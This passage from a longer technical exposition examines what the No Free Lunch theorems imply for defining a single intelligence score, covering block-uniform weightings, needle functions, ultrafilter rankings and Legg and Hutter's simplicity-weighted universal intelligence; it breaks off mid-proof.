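The block-uniform weighting in the table meets this condition, although an optimizer can learn something from its first try. The problems in which a has the value 0 have a total weight of 0.6, and among them b and c each have the value 1 with probability ½. If a has the value 1, that probability falls to ¼ for both. Trying a therefore changes how likely the optimizer is to find a 1 next, but gives it no reason to prefer b or c. The weighting on non-decreasing problems does not meet the condition, because the chance of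 a 1 before any tries is ¼ for a, ½ for b and ¾ for c.

Streeter worked out what the condition implies for *genetic algorithms*, evolutionary algorithms that represent candidates as strings of symbols. Under the condition, two strings that share 98% of their symbols are no more likely to have similar values than two that share 2%. He also imagines taking 1,000 samples from each of two families of strings and finding an average value of 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. Someone who accepts the condition has to treat this difference as a coincidence and expect the same from the next sample of either family. Streeter thinks that in many interesting problems we can predict that the first family will do better, and that anyone who rejects these implications has grounds for ignoring the theorem.

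### Needle functions

A *needle function* is 0 for every candidate except one, where it is 1. With $n$ candidates there are $n$ needle functions, one for each place the needle can be, and they form a block. If all $n$ functions have equal weight, all optimizers therefore tie on them.

Until an optimizer finds the needle it sees only 0s, so its rule always takes it through the candidates in the same order. The needle is equally likely to be at each of the $n$ positions in that order, and the average number of tries to find it is

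$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + n}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

Igel and Toussaint give a formula for problems where $k$ of the $n$ candidates are tied for best. The average number of tries to find one of them is $(n+1)/(k+1)$, because the $k$ best candidates divide the others into $k+1$ stretches of equal average length, and the search has to get through one stretch before it reaches the first of them. With one best candidate, the average is 2 tries for the three candidates a, b and c, and about 500,000 for a million candidates. A problem with two 1s on three candidates takes 4/3 tries on average.

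The problems in a closed set can have patterns. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) point out in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that needle functions have short descriptions. The description only has to state that the problem is a needle function and where the needle is, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits for $n$ candidates, or 20 bits for a million. Specifying a typical problem with values 0 and 1 on a million candidates takes about a million bits. A weighting that favours short descriptions, such as the universal distribution, therefore gives needle functions much more weight than most problems, even though no search method is good at solving them.

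### How rare exact ties are

Since a closed set consists of whole blocks, counting closed sets means counting the ways to choose blocks. The eight problems on a, b and c form four blocks, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 closed sets that aren't empty. There are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of problems in all, so about 6% of them are closed. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint proved the general formula for the share of sets that are closed:

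$$\frac{2^{\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}} - 1}{2^{|Y|^{|X|}} - 1}$$

The binomial coefficient in the numerator is the number of blocks. With four candidates and two possible values, 31 of the 65,535 sets are closed, or about 0.05%. The seven boxes have 823,543 fillings in 1,716 blocks, so about 1 in 2 to the power 821,827 sets is closed.

Block-uniform weightings are even rarer. A weighting of the eight problems is a set of eight numbers that sum to 1, so seven of them can vary freely. A block-uniform weighting has one number for each of the four blocks, and three of those can vary freely. Block-uniform weightings therefore form a three-dimensional slice of a seven-dimensional space, and a weighting picked at random from that space has probability zero of being block-uniform.

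These counts are weak evidence of how often ties arise in practice, because nobody picks sets of problems at random. They also treat all sets of problems as equally likely, which is the same kind of assumption that critics reject when the original theorem makes it about individual problems. Igel and Toussaint asked whether the few closed sets might be the ones people care about. They argued that this is unlikely because most real problems have some notion of which candidates are neighbours, and limits on how values can change between them.

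Suppose neighbouring boxes in the row never differ by more than 5 coins. Rising meets this limit, but one of its reshufflings puts the box with 7 coins next to the box with 1, a difference of 6. The set of fillings that meet the limit is therefore not closed under reshuffling. Igel and Toussaint proved that any limit on steepness prevents closure if it is smaller than the largest difference between two values in some problem in the set. A limit on the number of local low points (candidates with lower values than all their neighbours) also prevents closure if reshuffling could produce more low points than the limit allows.

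A set of problems that isn't closed under permutation only makes an advantage possible, which Igel and Toussaint call a "Free Appetizer". Wolpert and Macready add that knowing some structure exists doesn't justify choosing a particular optimizer. That choice requires knowing what the structure is, because an optimizer that does well on one uneven weighting can do badly on another, and these differences cancel out when averaged over all possible weightings.

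### Scores as inner products

An optimizer's grades on the eight problems can be written as a list of eight numbers. In the order of the table, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, a then b has the list (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and c then b has (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The weighting is also a list of eight numbers. An optimizer's cross-domain score is the *inner product* of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

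$$\text{score of } A = \sum_f p(f)\,v_A(f) = \vec{p}\cdot\vec{v}_A$$

Wolpert and Macready used this formula to describe the theorem geometrically. A list of eight numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each problem. The inner product of two arrows of fixed length increases as the angle between them decreases. Equal weights point along the diagonal, which makes the same angle with every axis. The theorem means that every optimizer's arrow has the same inner product with the diagonal.

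When every grade is 0 or 1, the arrows also have the same length, so they all make the same angle with the diagonal and lie on a cone around it. For finding a 1 within two tries, that angle is 30 degrees. The weighting on non-decreasing problems does not lie along the diagonal. It makes an angle of 52 degrees with the arrow for c then b and 66 degrees with the arrow for a then b. The optimizer whose arrow is closer to the weighting scores higher, so c then b beats a then b.

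Wolpert and Macready apply this picture to the *travelling salesman problem*, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. They say that years of research have produced algorithms whose arrows point in nearly the same direction as the weighting that describes the cases researchers care about. But nobody wrote that weighting down, and they think doing so would be hard.

If the weighting is known, one can in principle calculate the best optimizer by working backward from the last try, as Igel's review chapter *No Free Lunch Theorems* explains. The calculation first finds the candidate with the best expected grade for each record the optimizer could have before its last try. It then uses those results to find the best choice at the try before that, and so on back to the first. The number of possible records grows so quickly that this is impractical for most real problems.

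### Ties under a single performance measure

The two lists above differ only on 001 and 100, so the difference between the two optimizers' scores is the weight of 100 minus the weight of 001. They tie whenever those weights are equal, even if the weighting isn't block-uniform. The theorems of 2001 and 2004 require a tie under every performance measure, and a tie under a single measure requires fewer conditions.

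When the goal is to find a 1 within two tries, all optimizers tie if and only if the three problems with a single 1 have the same weight. Every optimizer fails on 000 and on one of those three, and succeeds on the rest, so the other weights don't affect the comparison. For example, every optimizer succeeds on half of the set {000, 110}, even though the set lacks 101 and 011, the other reshufflings of 110. Of the 255 non-empty sets of problems, 63 produce a tie under this measure, and 15 produce a tie under every measure.

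In 2005, Evan Griffiths and Pekka Orponen studied a measure that depends on the largest value seen in the first $k$ tries. Everitt and colleagues report that the conditions for a tie are much more intricate for this measure than in the general case, and that with a fixed measure an optimizer may have to respond to what it sees to gain an advantage. Consider the three equally weighted problems 012, 201 and 120, where the digits are the values of candidates a, b and c, and the aim is to find the 2 within two tries. Any two candidates chosen in advance include the 2 on two of the three problems, so all fixed orders tie. An optimizer that starts with a, then tries c if it sees a 0 and b if it sees a 1, always finds the 2. If it makes the opposite choices, it succeeds only on 201, where it finds the 2 on its first try.

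It is even easier to produce a tie among only certain optimizers. Darrell Whitley and Jonathan Rowe use the term *focus set* for a set of problems on which a given group of optimizers has the same average under a given measure. For example, Climber and Descender tie on a set of two problems, Rising and a copy of Rising with the contents of boxes 3 and 6 swapped. A closed set containing Rising would have to include all 5,040 orders.

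### The almost no free lunch theorem

An optimizer can do well on one problem and still fail on a huge number of problems that are nearly identical to it. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2001), in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics*, proved this in what they call the *almost no free lunch* theorem. The candidates are all strings of $n$ bits, and a problem $f$ gives each string one of $N$ values, from 0 to $N-1$. For any optimizer and any such problem, there are at least

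$$N^{\,2^{n/3}-1}$$

altered problems that differ from $f$ on at most $2^{n/3}$ strings, and on which the optimizer fails to find the best string within $2^{n/3}$ tries with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n/3}$.

Jansen gives a short proof, illustrated here with $n = 30$, so that there are about a billion strings, and an optimizer that makes 1,024 tries. Sorting the strings by their first 20 bits gives 1,048,576 groups of 1,024 strings each. The optimizer can reach at most 1,024 groups, so there is at least one group that it visits with probability 1/1,024 or less. Suppose the problem changes only inside that group, where one string gets the new top value $N$ and the other 1,023 get any of the old values. The optimizer behaves exactly as before unless it enters the group, so it almost certainly misses the new best string. With only two old values, there are $2^{1023}$ ways to fill the rest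 of the group.

Many of these altered problems are hardly more complicated than the original. Droste and colleagues showed that for exponentially many of them, the shortest program that computes the problem is longer than the shortest program for the original by at most an amount proportional to $n$. An altered problem can be described as the original with one exception, and specifying the exception takes little more than the $n$ bits of the exceptional string.

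The theorem is a reason not to draw conclusions from a few test problems. Igel notes in *No Free Lunch Theorems* that good results on one problem do not guarantee good results on others that seem closely related. But failure in the theorem means only that the optimizer misses the single best string. Its record on the altered problem is almost certainly the same as on the original, so it finds the same best value. If it found the value $N-1$ on the original problem, it falls one step short of the best on the altered one. The theorem also counts altered problems without weighting them, and they lower an optimizer's average only to the extent that the weighting gives them weight.

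## What the theorem implies for a single intelligence score

The No Free Lunch theorem is about averages over problems, and a single intelligence score is usually such an average. The argument from the theorem to unequal weights has four premises:

1. A system's score is a weighted average of its grades on individual problems.
2. The average covers every possible problem.
3. With equal weights, every system gets the same average.
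4. A score that is the same for every system measures nothing.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has to give some problems more weight than others. Premise 3 is the theorem itself, so it assumes that the system learns about a problem only by trying candidates, never repeats a try, and gets a grade that depends on the values it saw. The other three are decisions about what a score should be.

A score needs unequal weights to separate systems, but unequal weights are not enough, because all optimizers also tie under any block-uniform weighting, which gives a problem and its reshufflings the same weight. The score has to give more weight to some arrangements of the same values than to others. In the row of boxes, it could give Rising more weight than Scattered, although both contain the same seven amounts.

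The gap between two systems depends entirely on this favouritism. Take any weighting $p$ and replace each problem's weight with the average weight of its block. The result, $\bar p$, is block-uniform, so A and B tie under it. Subtracting that tie from the comparison leaves

$$\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B = \sum_f \bigl(p(f) - \bar p(f)\bigr)\bigl(v_A(f) - v_B(f)\bigr)$$

For example, the earlier weighting on the four problems whose values never decrease from a to b to c gave 0.75 to the optimizer that tries c then b, and 0.50 to the one that tries a then b. Making the weights equal within each block gives both optimizers 0.67, so the difference in their scores came entirely from the preference for problems with their 1s near c.

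*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind equal weights "misguided". It argues that if every raven anyone has seen is black, the next one doesn't seem equally likely to be black, white or half and half. This is a good objection to concluding from the theorem that learning is futile. It doesn't weaken the argument above, which considers equal weights only to show that a useful score cannot have them.

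### Optimization power under equal weights

Yudkowsky's formula for optimization power grades a result by its rarity, so it may seem to need no weights over problems. To apply the theorem to it, suppose there are four possible outcomes, and a system can bring about any of them but learns how much it likes an outcome only after bringing it about. The system could rank the four outcomes in 24 ways. The formula gives 2 bits for the best outcome, 1 bit for the second best, 0.415 bits for the third and 0 for the worst.

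If all 24 rankings have equal weight, any outcome the system picks is equally likely to have each rank. One blind pick therefore averages (2 + 1 + 0.415 + 0)/4, or 0.85 bits.

Now suppose the system tries two different outcomes and keeps the better one. The two outcomes are equally likely to have any of the six possible pairs of ranks. Three pairs include the best outcome, two have the second best as their better member, and one contains only the third and the worst. The average is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 0.415)/6, or 1.40 bits. Using the first result to decide what to try next doesn't change the average, because the 24 rankings are all reshufflings of one another and form a single block.

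With a very large number of outcomes, the average for one pick approaches log₂ e, or 1.44 bits, and the average for the best of $m$ picks approaches

$$\log_2 e \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}\right)$$

| Different outcomes tried | Average bits, four outcomes | Average bits, very many outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.01 |

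Under equal weights, any system that tries about 590,000 outcomes averages 20 bits. That score sounds impressive because 20 bits corresponds to hitting a one-in-a-million target.

Premise 4 therefore needs a small correction, because an equally weighted score does measure how many different outcomes a system has tried. It ranks a system with three tries above one with two, and it penalizes a system that forgets its tries and repeats them. It cannot distinguish systems by how well they choose what to try.

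The equally weighted average is also useful as a baseline. Wolpert and Macready propose it as one of three benchmarks that an optimizer should beat before anyone claims it suits a problem. The other two are the result of random search on that problem and the share of all possible optimizers that would have done worse. The baseline for optimization power is above zero, because blind choice averages 1.40 bits from two tries at four outcomes.

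The derivation doesn't cover a system that knows in advance which outcome is best and can choose it. Yudkowsky ranks outcomes by the preferences of the process itself, so a diner who knows her own tastes can pick her favourite of four dishes and score 2 bits under all 24 rankings. But a system may know what it wants without knowing how to get it. Suppose four unlabelled levers each produce one of the four outcomes, and all 24 ways of wiring them have equal weight. A system that knows which outcome it wants still averages 0.85 bits with one pull and 1.40 with two, unless it also knows the wiring.

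### Environments that respond to actions

The tie extends to interactive environments if their rewards have no pattern. This too is a derivation, and a small case shows how it works. A machine has a left and a right button. A player presses twice, and each press pays one coin or nothing. A deterministic environment fixes the payment after each of the six possible sequences of presses (L, R, LL, LR, RL and RR), so there are 2⁶ = 64 environments.

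Repeater always presses left. Learner also starts with left, then presses left again if it paid and right if it didn't. Learner earns 2 coins in the 16 environments where L and LL both pay, nothing in the 16 where neither L nor LR pays, and 1 coin in the other 32. Repeater, like every other policy (a rule for choosing actions), also earns 2 coins in 16 environments, nothing in 16 and 1 coin in 32.

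The general proof is the one for optimizers, with histories in place of candidates. A *history* is everything that has happened so far. It gets longer with every action, so no player meets the same history twice. If, under the weighting, the reward for each history is an independent draw from one distribution, the next reward has the same distribution whatever the player has seen or does. All policies therefore earn the same on average over any number of steps. This holds however detailed the observations are, provided they carry no information about later rewards.

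Learner's rule makes sense if a button that has paid will pay again. Each button always pays the same amount in only 4 of the 64 environments. Learner averages 1.25 coins on those four and Repeater averages 1.00. On the other 60, Learner averages 0.98 and Repeater 1.00. If 1% of the total weight goes to those four environments and the other 99% is spread equally over all 64, Learner averages only 0.0025 coins more than Repeater.

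Repeater does better than Learner in another set of environments, where each press switches that button from paying to not paying, or back. Repeater earns exactly one coin in each of them, while Learner averages 0.75.

This derivation also doesn't cover a player that knows all six payments in advance. Such a player can plan both presses and averages 1.59 coins over the 64 environments.

### A weighted average as a single test

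Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, give a general definition that covers scores of this kind. A *weighted intelligence measure* is any score of the form

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $V_\mu^\pi$ is its expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and the weights $w_\mu$ are any non-negative numbers. The sum runs over environments that a computer can simulate and in which every agent's expected total reward lies between −1 and 1. Legg and Hutter's measure is the standard example.

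Alexander and colleagues proved that, under weak technical conditions, any such measure equals performance in a single environment, up to a constant factor. This environment is a mixture that randomly selects one of the original environments at the start, with probability proportional to its weight, and then behaves like it. The selection is hidden from the agent.

The Two Coins Game illustrates this. Suppose a casino chooses at random each morning whether to use the fair coins or the loaded ones all day. A player who always guesses one head averages 41 cents a round, and a player who always guesses two averages 44.5 cents. Weighting the two versions of the game equally gives the same scores.

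Choosing weights therefore amounts to designing a single test. Equal weights on the 64 button environments correspond to a machine that ignores the buttons and tosses a fair coin at every press, which nobody would use to test intelligence. Everitt and colleagues make a related point about optimization. Almost all functions are random or nearly so, meaning they have no description much shorter than a list of their values, so equal weights fall mostly on them.

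Agents can be mixed in the same way. If an agent randomly chooses at the start whether to act as A or B, its score under every weighted intelligence measure is the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of choosing each. The agent therefore cannot score higher than the better of the two.

### Infinitely many environments

Legg and Hutter have a separate reason to weight environments unequally, because they count infinitely many of them. This argument doesn't depend on systems scoring equally, so it also applies to systems that know the rules in advance.

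But it doesn't show that the weights must favour particular arrangements. Suppose we include all problems with values 0 and 1 and any number $n \geq 1$ of candidates, and give each problem with $n$ candidates a weight of $4^{-n}$. There are $2^n$ such problems, so their total weight is $2^{-n}$, and the weights of all problems add up to 1. These weights are very unequal, since the problem 001 has a weight of 1/64 and a problem with ten candidates has a weight of about one in a million. But problems of the same size have equal weights, so all optimizers tie on each size and therefore tie overall.

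This example shows that a non-uniform distribution is not enough by itself to escape the theorem. Legg and Hutter's reply to critics is therefore incomplete when they say the theorem cannot apply to their measure "for the simple reason that we have not taken a uniform distribution". Their measure escapes the theorem because it weights environments by simplicity, which favours orderly arrangements of values over jumbled ones.

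One could try to weight an infinite list of environments equally by averaging a system's grades over the first hundred, then the first thousand, and so on, and taking the limit. But the limit depends on the order of the list, so the order has the same effect as a set of weights. If a system succeeds in every even-numbered environment and fails in every odd-numbered one, its average settles at 1/2. If we rearrange the same environments so that two successes follow each failure, it settles at 2/3.

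### Problems left off the list

Real tests contain a limited number of tasks, so premise 2 is false for all of them. But a problem left off a test has a weight of zero, so rejecting the premise still means accepting the conclusion that the weights are unequal.

Legg and Hutter describe the risk when discussing a proposal by Bringsjord and Schimanski, who would call a system intelligent if it excels at all established tests of human intelligence. A computer could have a separate program for each type of question, such as number sequences, patterns of shapes and verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and still be nearly useless at everything else. Testers can't rule this out for machines as they can for people.

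Legg and Hutter's own measure also leaves out some environments. It excludes those that no computer could simulate, partly because nobody could test an agent in them and partly because most would have little structure to learn from. Excluding environments for the second reason already favours those in which learning helps.

They also exclude environments that can pay a total reward of more than 1, which affects how much early rewards count relative to late ones. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning only 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the averages are about 0.9 and 0.36, but after 1,000 cycles the explorer leads with 0.936. Ranking the two agents therefore requires a decision about how to weight early and late rewards. With a cap on the total, the weighting depends on how quickly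 each environment's rewards shrink, so it becomes part of the choice of environments.

### Worst cases and counts of wins

Premise 1 can also be dropped, since an average is not the only way to combine grades. A tester could judge each system by its worst grade, which needs no weights. But the theorem implies that every optimizer has the same distribution of grades over all possible problems, and so the same worst grade. Any rule that combines the grades without regard to which problem each one came from therefore scores all optimizers equally.

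On the eight problems with candidates a, b and c, for instance, every optimizer has a worst grade of 0 because all three candidates score 0 on problem 000. Removing 000 doesn't help, because each optimizer still misses a 1 on some problem where another would have found it. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) describes a similar result for programs that learn to sort things into two classes. Every such program fails on some tasks where others succeed.

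Systems can differ in their worst grades on a shorter list of problems. On 001, 011 and 111, checking c then b always finds a 1, while checking a then b misses the 1 in 001, so their worst grades are 1 and 0. If we put 000 back on the list, both worst grades are 0. The comparison depends on which problems are on the list, and including even one that no system can solve gives every system the same worst grade.

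Counting wins compares two systems problem by problem and ignores the margin. It can separate systems even when all problems have equal weight, as with P and Q in the discussion of minimax distinctions, but the resulting ranking can be circular. Suppose candidates a, b and c have the values 3, 2 and 1 on the first of three equally weighted problems, 1, 3 and 2 on the second, and 2, 1 and 3 on the third, and three players each open a different candidate. The player who opens a beats the player who opens b on two of the three problems, and in the same way b beats c and c beats a. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, notes that many practical methods for comparing agents have this defect.

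Adding up each system's wins against a fixed pool of rivals avoids circular rankings, but the result then depends on which rivals are chosen. If the pool contains every possible optimizer, all optimizers tie again. Wolpert and Macready proved that the share of all optimizers that find a given collection of values on a problem depends only on which values the problem contains, not on where they are. If the grade depends only on the collection of values found, an optimizer with a given grade therefore beats the same number of rivals on every problem in a block. Since all optimizers get each grade equally often within a block, they all have the same total wins.

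### Environments as voters

Alexander compares two agents, A and B, by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" or "they are equal", depending on which agent earns more reward in it.

Arrow's impossibility theorem limits this when there are finitely many voters. In an election with three or more options, if a voting rule respects every unanimous preference and ranks any two options only by how voters rank those two, then one voter is a dictator whose preferences always become the result.

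Here a dictator would be a single environment that decides every comparison between agents. Alexander proved that no deterministic environment is fit for this role. For any agent, there is another that earns the same reward in that environment by ignoring everything it observes and repeating the first agent's actions. The single environment that can replace a weighted average is less vulnerable to this trick. Which environment it becomes is drawn in secret, so a fixed list of actions may not suit the one drawn.

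With infinitely many voters, rules without a dictator do exist. Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that they correspond to *free ultrafilters*. An *ultrafilter* specifies which sets of environments count as winning blocs, subject to four conditions:

- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- Any set that contains a winning bloc is also a winning bloc.
- The overlap of two winning blocs is a winning bloc.
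- For any set, either the set or everything outside it is a winning bloc.

An ultrafilter is free if no single environment is a winning bloc. Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments in which A earns more reward form a winning bloc. This ranking can't be circular, because if A beats B on one winning bloc and B beats C on another, then A beats C on their overlap, which is also a winning bloc.

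Choosing the weights now means choosing an ultrafilter, which in effect gives each set of environments either all the weight or none of it. For example, either the even-numbered environments get all the weight or the odd-numbered ones do. If A does better in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one, the ranking depends entirely on which half gets the weight, and nothing about intelligence favours either half.

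The method also gives no credit for combining the strengths of two agents. Alexander considers a team that behaves like A in some environments and like B in the rest, and proves that it always ranks equal to A or equal to B. Suppose the team behaves like A in the even-numbered environments, and these form a winning bloc. The team then ties with A, although it does better than A in every odd-numbered environment. This fits badly with the idea that intelligence means doing well in a wide range of environments.

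A ranking based on a free ultrafilter also does not depend on the results in any finite set of environments. If a finite set were a winning bloc, we could split it in two, and one part would also be a winning bloc. Repeating this would eventually leave a single environment as a dictator, but a free ultrafilter has no dictator. Any test that can be finished covers only finitely many environments, so its results have no effect on the ranking.

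The size of a win doesn't matter either, so an advantage of 10,000 in reward counts the same as one of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that for every environment there is another that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large, so the size of a reward depends partly on the choice of units.

Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can exhibit one. Alexander accepts that his comparisons are useless for concrete calculations and values them for the theorems they allow. He calls the ultrafilter a "master-parameter" that hides many complicated choices, and argues that a definition should leave arbitrary choices open. That makes the definition more general, but two people with different ultrafilters can still rank the same agents in opposite orders.

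### Reporting a profile

A tester could also report the grades separately. This avoids choosing weights for the parts of the profile, but it gives no single score. One system is then clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every part and better on at least one. If the profile lists every possible problem separately, this never happens, because any two optimizers whose grades differ must each beat the other on some problem.

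A shorter profile has to group problems together. The modern Stanford-Binet intelligence test, for example, covers five areas: fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory. The score for each area combines the answers to many questions, so it also depends on how those questions are weighted.

The choice of groups also determines which differences between optimizers a profile can show. If we group the eight problems by how many 1s they contain, every optimizer has the same profile for finding a 1 within two tries. If we group them by the value of c instead, trying c then b succeeds on all the problems where c is 1 and half of those where c is 0, while trying a then b succeeds on three quarters of each group.

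## Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity. An environment that a short computer program can produce counts for much more in their measure than one that needs a long program.

Their argument starts from an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. Its observations rule out some environments, but many usually remain, and the observations can't help it choose among those. The usual way to choose is *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

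Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, because the number in position $k$ is $2k$. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58. Test makers mark 58 wrong, and Legg and Hutter infer that using Occam's razor well is already part of what people mean by intelligence. This is evidence about what people reward in tests, not evidence that sequences in the world tend to continue in the simplest way.

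Legg and Hutter consider it intelligent to follow Occam's razor even when doing so fails in a particular case. In one example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After a few rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. But the questioner secretly plans to shoot a player who says yes in round 13, so someone who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer. They want a measure that rewards such reasoning on average.

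Legg and Hutter also distinguish an environment's complexity from its difficulty, meaning how hard it is to earn reward there. An environment with very complicated observations is complex, but it is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Occam's razor concerns explanations of the whole environment, so they base the weights on complexity rather than difficulty.

### Complexity in bits

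The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, such as a string of 0s and 1s, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\,\ell(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and $U$ is the *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs the programs. Choosing $U$ amounts to choosing a programming language. Changing $U$ alters all complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to change how agents rank.

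A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 in a loop. Most strings have no such short program. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

The *universal distribution* gives an object $x$ a weight of $2^{-K(x)}$, so each extra bit in its shortest program halves its weight. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin toss, the chance of producing a particular 20-bit program is one in $2^{20}$, and a particular 21-bit program is half as likely. The reference machine must be able to detect where a program ends, so no valid program may be the beginning of another. This rule also keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1, even over infinitely many environments.

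No program can compute $K$ for every object. To know that a program is the shortest one that produces an object, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those keep running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop and produce the object.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define the *universal intelligence* of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

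The sum runs over $E$, the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. This set represents the "wide range of environments" in the informal definition. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and it represents the agent's ability to achieve goals. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ applies Occam's razor by giving simpler environments more weight. An environment may involve chance as long as a computer can calculate the probabilities. Tossing a fair coin is a simple environment because a short program can express the rule "heads and tails are equally likely", even though a long record of the tosses usually has no short program.

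An environment's weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, so one that takes 10 more bits counts 1,024 times less. If a program for chess is 500 bits longer than a program for a machine with one button that always gives a reward, then perfect chess adds $2^{500}$ times less to the score than a perfect result on the button machine.

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some familiar kinds of agent. They expect an agent that acts at random to score lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. It earns reward where every action is rewarded, but it cannot exploit any pattern. The chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well in one environment, but that environment has a tiny weight. It misses the most basic patterns elsewhere, so its score is also very low.

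Their simple learner keeps a table of the rewards it has received for each action, given each observation. It takes the action with the best record for the current observation nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. They rank this learner above both the random agent and Deep Blue.

They argue for these rankings without proving them. They claim that the simple learner beats the random agent in almost all environments, but one of their own examples seems to be an exception. The agent can go up or down, and in cycle $k$ it earns a reward of $2^{-k}$ if its action differs from its previous one and nothing otherwise. An agent that alternates collects every reward, and a random agent gets half as much on average. The simple learner has no record of its own last action, so it tends to repeat the action that was just rewarded, which earns nothing, and it should do worse than the random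 agent.

An agent that favors actions with a good record ranks above the random agent only if the environments where a good record continues have more total weight than those where it doesn't. This is plausible, but weighting by simplicity doesn't guarantee it, because short programs can produce both kinds of environment.

A learner whose table covers the last two cycles can discover the alternation, and Legg and Hutter rank it higher. An agent that plans ranks higher still. In their playground example, resting at the bottom of a slide in cycle $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next cycle gives $2^{-(k+1)}$. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting twice, but an agent that considers only its next reward will rest.

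AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score because it maximizes the same weighted sum that defines the score. It weights every computable environment that fits its history by $2^{-K}$ and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it needs the value of $K$, which is uncomputable.

### Environments above 100 bits

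Alexander objects that this weighting is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

Only finitely many environments have a complexity of 100 bits or less, because there are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs that short. Infinitely many environments are more complex, and how little weight they get depends on the language. Suppose a language has nine instructions and an end-of-program symbol, and we write programs by drawing these ten symbols at random. Each symbol counts as 3.32 bits, so a program is longer than 100 bits if the first 30 draws do not include the end symbol. The chance of that is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. Some of these long programs produce environments that also have a shorter program, so the environments that really are that complex get less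 than this 4% of the weight.

But if a weighting of infinitely many environments has a finite total, some finite set of environments has 99% of the weight, and almost all environments are outside it. The complaint therefore applies to weighted averages in general, and the choice of weighting only decides which finite set matters. Alexander's own proposal, based on ultrafilters, goes to the other extreme and ignores the results in any finite set.

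The concentration on short programs is still a drawback if we want a score to reflect particular skills. A program that simulates a hospital or a courtroom would surely be much longer than 100 bits, so competence there would barely affect an agent's universal intelligence. But an agent can't score well by memorizing the answers, because there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible 100-bit programs. It would need some general way to discover patterns.

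### A free lunch under the universal distribution

To ask whether this weighting escapes the No Free Lunch theorem for optimization, we need the corresponding weighting of problems. It gives a problem $f$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$, where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program for $f$ that is given the lists of candidates and possible values. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is a natural choice if some unknown computer program generated the problem. With no reason to prefer one program to another, we can model the program as a series of coin tosses. This treats all sequences of tosses alike, much as Wolpert and Macready treat all problems alike, but it gives problems very uneven weights.

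Streeter proved in 2003 that optimizers do not all perform equally well under such a weighting if some problem has a short program and many reshufflings. Suppose a problem has a program of $k$ bits, so its weight is at least $2^{-k}$. The weights add up to at most 1, so at most $2^k$ problems can weigh that much. If the problem has more than $2^k$ reshufflings, some of them must weigh less than it does, and the weighting is not block-uniform. For example, take a row of 100 boxes, where the first box holds one coin, the second holds two, and so on. The row has 100! reshufflings, or about $2^{525}$, so the condition holds if a program shorter than 525 bits, or about 65 bytes, can describe the row.

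Streeter also considered giving equal weight to every problem with a program up to some maximum length, and no weight to the rest. If candidates are 32 bytes long and values take one byte, all optimizers can perform equally well only if the maximum length is above $9 \times 10^{77}$ bits or below a few dozen bytes. He acknowledged that his proofs do not show that any optimizer beats random search.

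Everitt and colleagues gave a proof whose condition is easier to interpret, since it requires only that there are enough candidates. It compares two needle functions, which have the value 1 at one candidate and 0 at all others:

- Let $f$ have its 1 at the first candidate on the list. A program for $f$ only has to state this rule, so its length is at most some constant $c_f$, however long the list is.
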